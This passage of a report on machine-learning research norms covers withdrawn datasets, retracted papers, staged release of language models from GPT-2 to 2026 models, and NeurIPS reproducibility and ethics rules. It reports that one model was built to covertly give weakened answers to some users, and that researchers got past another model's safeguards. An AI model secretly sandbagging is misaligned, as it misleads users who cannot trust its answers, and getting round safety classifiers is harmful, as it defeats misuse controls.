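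LAION cleaned the list with help from child protection organisations that keep about 16 million digital fingerprints of illegal images. It had computed fingerprints of the pictures on its own list in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so it could compare the two sets without anyone opening a picture. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Stanford, and published the corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, a little over eight months after the withdrawal.

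LAION presents 2,236 as an upper limit because many of those links were probably dead, but the limit holds only for images that child protection organisations already knew about. A fingerprint cannot match a picture that nobody has reported, so the list may still contain others. As a further precaution, LAION removed tens of millions of links that an automatic filter had rated as probably pornographic and whose captions contained suspicious words.

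Those extra deletions also let owners of old copies clean them safely. An owner can compare a copy with the new list and delete any links the new list lacks. Nobody can use this comparison to pick out the illegal links, because they are hidden among millions of other deleted links.

Unlike Microsoft, LAION explained the problem, asked people to stop using the old version, and gave them a replacement and a way to repair their copies. People who held the images also had a strong legal reason to cooperate, because possessing such material is a crime in many countries. It is unknown how many cooperated. When LAION released the new version, it was still appealing to laboratories that used the old one, so some had evidently not switched by then.

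The new list does not change models already trained on the old one, including early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator with open weights. Researchers are developing methods to make a trained model "unlearn" particular examples, but Luccioni and colleagues cite work in which details of deleted data could still be recovered after retraining. The photo app Ever deleted its models only because a US regulator required it.

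### A standard procedure, and how much of it exists

Luccioni and colleagues saw the early withdrawals as improvised and proposed a procedure for future ones. The makers of a dataset would publish a deprecation report that explains why they are withdrawing it, how they will cut off access, and what should happen to derivatives. In the report, they would also set a timetable, let users appeal, say who may still see the data (for example, to audit it), and tell authors what to declare if they use it in a paper.

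Each dataset would have a permanent identifier, like a journal article's DOI, so that anyone following an old reference would reach the report instead of a dead page. A body such as NeurIPS or the ACM would keep a central registry of withdrawn datasets, and conferences could reject papers whose authors did not confirm that they had avoided those datasets.

As an example, the proposal describes an imaginary laboratory that withdraws a collection of six million faces. The laboratory emails everyone who downloaded the data, asks another site to delete its copy within 30 days, and keeps one copy for approved auditors. It can contact its users only because it recorded their addresses from the start. DukeMTMC's makers had not required users to give any information, so in 2019 they had no list of people to write to. The success of a withdrawal therefore depends largely on decisions the makers take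 when they first release the data.

Parts of the proposal exist. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hugging Face and Kaggle, a site for data science contests, now issue DOIs for datasets. The NeurIPS rule against using withdrawn datasets resembles the proposed check on papers, although it does not make authors fear rejection in the same way. But Longjohn and colleagues found still no standard process for withdrawing a dataset, and notices scattered across news articles, papers and laboratory websites.

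Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to their code and data, was the nearest thing to a registry of withdrawn datasets. Its page for Tiny Images carried a warning that the dataset "has been retracted and should not be used". The site also marked MS-Celeb-1M as withdrawn, and Google's search engine for datasets picked up that label. Meta, which owned Papers with Code, closed it in July 2025, so researchers can no longer find the warnings there. Luccioni and colleagues had cautioned that a registry would need a well-funded institution committed to maintaining it.

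It is hard to say whether clearer notices would reduce use. Tiny Images should be a good test, since its makers explained why they withdrew it and asked people to delete their copies. But nobody seems to have counted its later use the way Peng did for the face datasets. Luccioni and colleagues report only that it was still circulating widely.

The makers' request does not settle whether datasets derived from Tiny Images should also go out of use. CIFAR-10, one of the most popular benchmarks in machine learning, consists of pictures selected from Tiny Images, but its ten categories are all animals and vehicles. Using it does not repeat the slurs, so a ban on every derivative would have discarded some harmless ones. Tencent ML-Images, a related dataset that also drew on WordNet, did share the problem but escaped attention. Prabhu and Birhane found that it still had at least 315 of the 1,593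 person categories that ImageNet's team had marked for removal.

### Retracted papers

Scientific journals already have most of what Luccioni and colleagues want for datasets. When a journal retracts a paper, it normally publishes a notice, the paper keeps its DOI, and a public database run by Retraction Watch and Crossref lists it. Researchers still cite retracted papers. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew a random sample of 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free index of research. Of the 397 papers it contained, 212 (53%) had been cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction.

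Lack of information can't fully explain this, because OpenAlex flags 392 of the 397 as retracted. The late citations weren't all warnings, either. Gracia confirmed 24 of them in detail and found that none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the paper's results. These are only examples and can't be used to estimate a rate, because the exercise failed its own accuracy check. Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool used in the study, and an AI model did the reading, but the 53% comes from citation records, not from that reading.

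The median retracted paper in the sample received one late citation, and a single paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210 such citations. MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were used hundreds of times in one year, but it is unfair to compare them with the typical retracted paper, because Peng and colleagues chose those two datasets for their popularity.

A better reason to expect withdrawn datasets to persist more than retracted papers is that researchers can usually drop a citation easily, but if they give up a benchmark, they can no longer compare their results with earlier work. A registry and clear notices would leave them no excuse for not knowing about a withdrawal, but they would still lose that comparison if they stopped using the dataset.

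Retracted papers also reach AI systems, much as old photographs reach new face datasets. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted ones, 79% of them with no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection. A related experiment with errors in EU law suggests that labels could help. Gracia showed five language models the original and corrected versions of a passage and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than guessing. When each version was dated and the correction was marked as such, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time.

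## Did staged release of language models become the norm?

Withdrawn datasets stayed in use because other people already had copies. A model's developer can avoid that problem by deciding how much to release, and to whom, before anyone else has a copy. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2, releasing it in four stages over nine months. Few developers adopted the practice. In 2026 OpenAI and its rival Anthropic revived it in a different form, once their models could find serious flaws in widely used software.

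### Why OpenAI held back GPT-2

Machine learning researchers expected each other to publish code and trained weights with their papers. But *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) noted that few researchers or laboratories always published a system others could run, and that researchers often left out details needed to repeat the work. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and states might exploit AI, observed that researchers withheld results mostly to protect intellectual property. For dangerous work, it suggested either assessing the risk before publication or sharing results only with organisations that met certain standards of security and ethics.

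OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue almost any opening with paragraphs of plausible prose. In its announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit. The company worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing, so it published a paper and a much smaller model but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

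OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could rebuild the model and publish it, but thought that few would do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss what such systems might lead to. The company called its decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

### Four steps in nine months

In May OpenAI replaced the refusal with a plan to release a family of models, from smallest to largest, and study the effects of each before releasing the next. The sizes below come from *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process. The company's earlier posts gave slightly lower figures for the three smaller models. The credibility scores come from a Cornell University survey in which people rated text from the three larger models.

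| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Model size was a rough measure of danger, because larger models wrote more coherently. Before releasing the larger models to the public, OpenAI gave four research groups access to them under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Besides the Cornell group, these were a Middlebury Institute team studying how extremists might use GPT-2, a University of Oregon team looking for bias, and a University of Texas at Austin team working on detecting the model's output.

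When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported that credibility had risen by 0.65 points between the second model and the third, but by only 0.19 between the third and the full one, so the last step seemed to add little risk. But a developer who compares each model only with the one before it can add a lot of risk over several releases without any single release looking dangerous.

OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but did not think it was accurate enough to use alone. For example, if the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and 1 in 100 articles on a website came from GPT-2, then among 10,000 articles it would catch 95 of the 100 by GPT-2 but also flag 495 written by people. More than four in five of the flagged articles would be human-written.

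The Middlebury group showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the model. Its staff monitored public forums, where some people discussed using GPT-2 for spam or phishing but gave no sign of writing the software to do it. Solaiman and colleagues concede that this monitoring could have missed skilled criminals and governments. The lack of visible misuse also doesn't establish that the delay prevented harm, since there may have been little harm to prevent.

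### Could delay work if others could rebuild the model?

In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2 model, two master's students at Brown University published their own version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience with language models and that the work cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided.

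The students didn't have OpenAI's training data or code. But OpenAI had explained that it collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, so the students collected similar pages. They also adapted the code of Grover, a model built by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington for research on fake news. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard tests. Grover's makers had also released their model in stages, much as OpenAI had, but their code helped the students get around OpenAI's delay.

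The replication suggests that OpenAI's delay kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months rather than nine. In November, OpenAI noted that others had released even larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

A six-month delay can still be useful if people spend it on defences. But Vanya Cohen, one of the two students, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 are the best tools for recognising their own output. OpenAI had partly addressed this problem by giving its partners the full model and, in May, publishing a large set of sample outputs from all four sizes so that anyone could work on detection. The samples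 helped researchers who needed examples of the text, but not those who needed the model itself.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had also planned to publish a replica, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His decision made little difference once the Brown students had published their own replica. A delay lasts only until someone else who can build the model publishes it, and in 2019 students with a grant of computing time could build it.

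Other critics called the announcement a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, approved of a gradual release but doubted it needed so much fanfare. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would one day have to handle much riskier systems and needed examples to learn from. That explains why OpenAI acted in public, but OpenAI could also have wanted attention, which even a sincere warning attracts. Solaiman and colleagues think the press coverage also prompted much of the talk of misuse on the forums.

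Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, saw little use in staging the release of GPT-2 because it was so easy to replicate, but thought doing so might set a precedent. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) offers a way to decide which models would be better candidates. Publishing research can help both attackers and defenders, and which of them gains more depends partly on how many people could reproduce the work anyway and how hard it is to protect against misuse. GPT-2 was a poor candidate because many people could rebuild it and there was no quick way to protect readers from convincing fake text. By contrast, when a program has a flaw, its maintainers can fix it and send the fix to every user.

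### From delayed weights to rented access

A few organisations followed OpenAI's example in 2019. Grover was released in stages, Hugging Face kept some of its language models private, and the software company Salesforce published its model CTRL with an analysis of the social implications. In deciding to publish, Salesforce tried out a process based on work by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include OpenAI and which was developing norms for responsible publication. Peter Eckersley, the Partnership's research director, called the GPT-2 release a useful experiment that had shown how many details such decisions involve.

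*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later recommended a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access to a model. If the developer decides, outside auditors may fear that it will cut them off for reporting something unflattering. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, asked whether institutions should seriously discuss the ethics of publishing a piece of work before publishing it. Researchers who knew more about AI safety were more likely to say yes. But nobody, including the Partnership and the proposed board, was in a position to stop a company from posting a model's weights.

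The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, a history of staged release, concludes that the practice did not catch on and that companies chose to test their models, add safeguards and then release them. This slightly overstates the case for OpenAI, which offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an online interface, and at first only to people it admitted from a waiting list. But OpenAI kept the model on its own computers, charged customers for its replies, and no longer planned to publish the weights eventually. Meta, by contrast, published the weights of its LLaMA models.

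A company that runs its model behind an interface can watch for misuse, block a customer or switch the model off. It loses these controls once it publishes the weights, so it cannot reverse any step in a staged release of weights. A staged release also fails if someone leaks the weights before the last step. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service and intended to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked after 12 days.

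Companies also became more secretive about how they made their models. OpenAI had published GPT-2's size and described its training data well enough for students to imitate both. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it did not disclose the model's size or how it had put together the training data, and gave competition and safety as reasons.

### Withholding for safety and withholding for profit

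A company may withhold a model because people could cause harm with it, or because a release would help its competitors or give away what it sells. If the reason is safety, the company should be willing to release the model once the danger has passed. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) warned that organisations could use "alternative release strategies" as a loophole to protect their financial interests.

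It is easier to tell whether a company is withholding a model for safety or for profit once its safety argument no longer applies. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and it had no product based on the model to protect, so profit is an unlikely explanation for the delay. But OpenAI still withheld GPT-3's weights after Meta and others had published models of similar ability, when secrecy could hardly have kept the capability from anyone.

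This test takes years, though, and it works only if someone else publishes a comparable model. Until then, outsiders can't easily find out how dangerous the model is without access to it. The company decides who gets that access and stands to gain from restricting it.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not sell to the public. The model is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company wanted to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

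Anthropic had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI did in 2019. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In a test based on known flaws in Firefox, Mythos Preview produced a working attack 181 times, while Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

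Outsiders could check part of this. Willison (2026), an independent developer, looked up a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that an Anthropic researcher said was 27 years old. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, he reported finding a repair made in March 2026 and seeing that the surrounding code was that old. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and of curl, a common tool for transferring data, who had noticed that AI-written reports of security flaws had recently gone from mostly worthless to often good. He thought the caution was justified this time, though he remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to generate publicity.

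By restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic also gave up public sales of its best model. It still published a long safety report, or system card, for the model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published one for a model it was not selling.

### OpenAI's three levels of access

Anthropic's head start over OpenAI was short, as OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which no earlier model had completed. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Ten runs are too few to tell which model is better, but they show that the two were close.

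OpenAI let the public use GPT-5.5 and restricted what they could do with it. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives different users different versions:

| Version | Who can use it | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | Standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Vetted defenders | Fewer refusals of defensive security work |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, in preview from 7 May | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | Fewest refusals, with stricter identity checks and controls |

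OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained the most restricted version mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than the public one. With GPT-2, by contrast, the public got weaker models until the last step. The newer system gives the public a strong model early, but relies on safeguards that have to withstand anyone who tries to get past them. Anthropic's first approach relied instead on choosing trustworthy partners and on nobody stealing the weights.

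### The public version of Mythos

On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic adopted a similar system. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced a single new model under two names. Anyone could use Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers checked for risky requests. When they detected one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model answered it. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It gave Mythos 5, which had some of these safeguards removed, to the partners that already had Mythos Preview.

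Anthropic said that its safeguards were now strong enough for a general release. In April it had made wider access to models of this class depend on better safeguards, so the decision fits its stated reason for the restriction. But the company also had reasons to hurry. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, points out that the release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares on the stock market. Some of the staging was also due to limited computing capacity rather than safety. Anthropic expected high and unpredictable demand, so it planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough capacity.

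A less visible restriction caused more trouble. Anthropic had designed Fable 5 to give weakened answers, without telling the user, when asked for help developing frontier AI models. The company disclosed this in the system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that the restriction would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to violate Anthropic's terms.

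Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports the reaction to the policy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible, though not to remove it.

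Anthropic might impose such a rule because it feared reckless competitors or wanted to stay ahead of all competitors. Secrecy made the critics more suspicious, but they could not establish the motive even when they knew what the restriction was, whom it affected and how the company justified it.

### The government intervenes

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. It could do this within hours because it had not released the weights. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic added a new classifier, the government lifted the order, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

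Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The company argued that the directive met neither condition, since other models could find the same minor flaws. It later listed several such models, including Kimi K2.7, one of a series of Chinese open-weight models.

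This comparison is only limited evidence that open-weight models had caught up. Even one of Anthropic's small, cheap models could reproduce the one attack in Amazon's report, so the tasks were too easy to separate strong models from weak ones or to show whether Kimi K2.7 had the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Once an open-weight model reaches that level, restricting other models will do much less to keep attackers from gaining those abilities, just as withholding GPT-2 achieved little after the Brown students published their copy.

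The US government asked OpenAI to limit its next release, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first request of its kind before a launch, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of approved organisations at around 20. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the limit as a short-term step but argued that it should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from users, including defenders. The preview began on 26 June, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the general release followed on 9 July. Because OpenAI staged this release at the government's request, it is weak evidence that staged release had become a norm among developers.

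### Shorter delays and permanent levels

Anthropic and OpenAI continued to restrict their strongest models for the rest of the year, but the public waited less and less.

| Restricted version | Version for the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full model (February 2019) | The same model (November 2019) | 9 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) | Claude Fable 5 (9 June) | 63 days |
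| GPT-5.6 (26 June) | The same models (9 July) | 13 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (by 1 September) | None |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | The same model, with safeguards | About a week, as planned |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) | None |

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the level OpenAI calls "Critical" for cybersecurity. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that selected cybersecurity and business customers received it first. Paying users were to follow over the next week (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI planned a shorter wait for the model it rated as more dangerous. It may have had good reason to trust its newer safeguards, but a week gives outsiders little time to study a model before its wider release.

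Longer delays still happen. On 29 September, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that OpenAI had called off a release and that GPT-6.1 would probably be late.

Giving some users more access than others has lasted better as a practice than delaying release. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as generally available and Mythos 5.1 as limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. By November, Anthropic was inviting organisations to apply for the less restricted version through two verification programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Most users will probably never receive that version, so this is closer to a licence for certain customers than to a stage before full release.

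The clearest examples all come from these two companies. Google and Microsoft took part in Project Glasswing, but as partners with early access to someone else's model. Developers that publish open weights can't adopt the system in full, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

### Did 2019 set a precedent?

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote OpenAI's February 2019 announcement with four others and later helped found Anthropic, the company behind Project Glasswing. In May 2019, OpenAI shared its larger models with partners in the AI and security communities while the public had only the smaller ones. Project Glasswing resembles this arrangement more closely than it resembles the release by size.

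GPT-2's staged release had little effect on what developers did over the next seven years. Researchers and companies published the weights of increasingly capable models, and OpenAI never again released a flagship model in stages by size. Restricted release returned when Anthropic could point to real flaws in real programs and a delay gave defenders time to repair them. Neither was true of GPT-2. The practice therefore looks more like a reinvention by people who remembered the first attempt than a norm that had lasted.

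On the five-step scale, the 2019 correction reached "adopted" at OpenAI and a few other organisations but never "complied with" across the field. The 2026 version has reached "adopted" at two of the leading companies, under growing pressure from the US government. Its effectiveness depends on how many of the flaws found through Project Glasswing were repaired by maintainers before attackers had a comparable model. Eight months is too short a time to call it durable.

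## Did conference rules on code, checklists and ethics statements change what papers contain?

One company decided how to stage GPT-2's release, but a conference can set rules for thousands of authors because it can reject their papers. Since 2019 conferences have asked authors to share code, fill in a checklist and discuss possible harms. Authors shared code more often, but it is unclear whether their results became more reliable. NeurIPS required a separate ethics statement for only one year. Organisers rarely rejected papers on any of these grounds, though in 2026 they were much stricter about text written by AI.

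### Results that others could not repeat

Machine learning results can be hard to repeat because papers leave out details that affect them, even though most experiments run entirely on computers and should be easier to repeat than experiments in biology. These details can include the random numbers that training starts with and the hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers fix before training, such as how strongly the program adjusts its weights after each mistake.

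Joelle Pineau, of McGill University and Facebook's AI laboratory, looked for such details in 50 papers from 2018 on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The papers came from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Pineau and Sinha (2019), in *Machine Learning Reproducibility*, give the results:

| What the paper included | Share of papers |
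|---|---|
| All hyperparameters for the new method | 90% |
| All hyperparameters for the older methods it was compared with | 60% |
| A link to code | 55% |
| How the researchers chose the hyperparameters | 20% |
| Some form of test on held-out data | 10% |
| A test of statistical significance | 5% |

The gap between the top two rows matters because researchers can make a new method look better by tuning it more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Few of the papers tested whether the improvement might be due to chance. This was a small sample from one subfield, but *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites work from other areas in which new methods stopped looking better once someone tuned the old ones properly.

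An attempt to reproduce 255 papers succeeded for 63.5% of them. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who trust their results may be more willing to help, in which case the comparison exaggerates the effect of their help. Still, it suggests that many failures came from missing information rather than false findings, and shared code might supply that information.

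Researchers also did not discuss misuse in their papers. They could publish a better way to generate faces or imitate voices without mentioning impersonation, and NeurIPS did not require them to address such risks until 2020.

### The 2019 reproducibility programme

In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a policy on sharing code, a compulsory checklist and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. Pineau helped run all three.

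The code policy was mild. Organisers expected authors who presented experiments with a new algorithm to submit their code, but only after acceptance, and they did not enforce this. Authors could submit a rewritten version of the code they had used, or code that would not run without private data, special hardware or paid software, if they explained what was missing.

| Conference | Policy on code | Papers with code at submission | In the final version |
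|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may include it | Not reported | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Strongly encouraged, and counts in the decision | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected, not enforced | 40% | 74.4% |

The policy may not fully explain this large one-year rise. ICML reached 67% a few months earlier under its own policy, so code sharing was probably becoming more common anyway.

The NeurIPS 2019 figures are also self-reported. Authors said they had supplied code with 40% of submissions, and at least one reviewer confirmed it for 71.5% of those papers, or about 29% of all submissions. Some reviewers may have missed a link. Pineau and colleagues report no similar check on the 74.4% figure.

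Reviewers said on 5,298 review forms that code was available. They had looked at it in 2,255 cases and found it useful in 1,315.

The checklist's questions included whether a paper described its data, hyperparameters, number of runs and computing equipment. Authors could answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable". They marked error bars, which show how much a result varies between runs, as "not applicable" for 36% of submissions. Only about 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so many of that 36% probably included experiments for which error bars would have made sense. About a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful.

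For the challenge, volunteers from 73 institutions signed up to reproduce 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted. Many were students doing a course project. They found that few papers could simply be labelled reproducible or not, so the organisers reasonably did not calculate a success rate. Without one, we can't tell from the challenge whether the papers of 2019 were easier to reproduce than those of 2018.

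### Why shared code does not guarantee a sound result

A result is reproducible in Pineau's sense if someone can run the original code on the original data and get the same number. The result can still be wrong, and a common cause is data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training.

Suppose a team trains a program to detect pneumonia in 10,000 chest X-rays from 2,000 patients. The team splits the X-rays at random into a training set and a test set, so most patients have X-rays in both. The program can learn to recognise a patient's ribs and recall the diagnosis, and it scores 95% on the test. At another hospital, where every patient is new, it scores 70%. Anyone who reruns the team's code will still get 95%, because the code repeats the faulty split.

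Shared code makes a mistake in dividing the data easier to find, but someone has to read the code and consider how the team made the division. The checklist asked authors to explain that division, which also helps an attentive reviewer. A "yes" shows only that the authors say they explained it, not that they divided the data correctly.

Pineau and colleagues wrote that they had no conclusive evidence that the programme had improved the quality of papers. They listed the accuracy of checklist answers and the long-term value of the submitted code as open questions. On the five-step scale, code sharing reached "complied with" within a year, even though nobody enforced it. The evidence doesn't support a rating of "effective", which would require measuring how many published results hold up when retested.

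### The broader impact statement of 2020

In 2020, the NeurIPS call for papers required authors to discuss the "potential broader impact of their work", including its ethical aspects and both good and bad outcomes (quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*). The statement did not count towards the page limit. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), official guidance was limited, and authors were unsure how reviewers would judge the statements and would have liked examples.

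That study analysed the themes in 300 of the statements. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) covers all 1,898 and summarises the earlier findings. Authors wrote about privacy, jobs and the environment, and also about efficiency and robustness, which are as much technical merits of a method as effects on society. They varied in how specific and certain they were, and some recommended ways to reduce harm.

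Authors wrote about the consequences of their work when the conference required it, so the rule changed what papers contained, at least for a year. But these predictions are hard to check, and authors could write them after finishing the research, when it was too late to choose a different project or dataset.

The organisers of the next conference dropped the separate section. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors had wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. The new checklist combined questions on reproducibility with questions on limitations, research ethics and negative societal impact. The organisers built it into the paper template so that authors would see the questions while writing.

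The checklist was an improvement in some ways. It covered more topics, asked specifically about harms rather than inviting authors to praise their own work, and gave examples such as surveillance and disinformation. But any discussion of harm now had to fit within the page limit. The organisers raised that limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra page for societal impact, but authors could use it for another experiment instead. They could also answer "no" to many of the checklist's questions without risking rejection.

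Beygelzimer and colleagues defended this leniency. They wanted reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations, and punishing "no" would have encouraged authors to answer "yes" even when it was false. The drawback is that authors can answer "no" without changing the paper, so readers can learn from the checklist that a paper has no error bars but still not get them.

### How ethics review works

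NeurIPS also began reviewing some papers for ethical problems in 2020. Technical reviewers flag papers that may have a problem, and ethics reviewers, many from outside machine learning, then comment on them. The authors can reply, and in serious cases the programme chairs, who run the selection, can reject the paper.

*Examining responsibility and deliberation* (2022) states that a paper could not be rejected solely on ethical grounds in 2020, the pilot year, but the call for papers explicitly allowed it. Only papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics reviewers that year. There were 13 such papers, and the chairs rejected four of them.

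The process grew quickly, mainly because NeurIPS extended it to papers with little chance of acceptance.

| Year | Papers flagged | Share of submissions | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, main track | 265 of 9,122 | 2.9% | Eight accepted on conditions, one rejected |
| 2022, both tracks | 474 of 10,858 | 4.4% | Rejection or conditional acceptance recommended for four dataset papers |
| 2023, both tracks | 502 of 13,321 | 3.8% | Not reported |

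All eight papers that the NeurIPS chairs accepted conditionally in 2021 eventually appeared. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) explains that the chairs rejected the ninth because its authors could not realistically have fixed the problems in time. A separate track for datasets also rejected one paper, partly for ethical reasons. ICLR also accepted five papers conditionally in 2023.

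Ethics review was not mainly meant to reject papers, and Bengio and colleagues report that some authors improved theirs substantially. Ethics reviewers most often asked for more discussion of the risks, but sometimes asked for new experiments or a different dataset. Authors replied to 31% of the reviews, but this is a poor measure of how many papers changed, since others may have revised their papers without replying.

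A bigger weakness is that chance largely determines which papers get an ethics review. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS sent the same 882 papers to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Technical reviewers also missed papers that used withdrawn datasets. The chairs found these papers late in the process by searching for the datasets' names.

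Ethics reviewers often disagreed as well. Among papers with two ethics reviews, the reviewers were split on whether there was any problem in about 26% of cases, and agreed that there was none in about 35%. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, similarly found no apparent problem in 103 of 419 flagged papers in the main track. (They counted 500 flagged papers that year across both tracks, against 474 in the following year's report.)

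The chairs of NeurIPS (2023) took that year's lower share of papers flagged for ethics review as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. This is plausible for dataset papers, where the share fell from 25% to 11%. In the main track, a change to the review form could explain the fall. Reviewers in 2023 had to name a specific concern, but 80 of the papers flagged in 2022 were flagged without one. Excluding those 80, the main track's share rose from 2.7% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023.

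### NeurIPS rules in 2026, and who checks the answers

The checklist is still compulsory at NeurIPS (2026), and a broader impact section is still optional. The conference encourages authors to upload code but doesn't require it. The *Paper information checklist* lets authors answer "no" if they justify it, for example by explaining that error bars would take too much computing.

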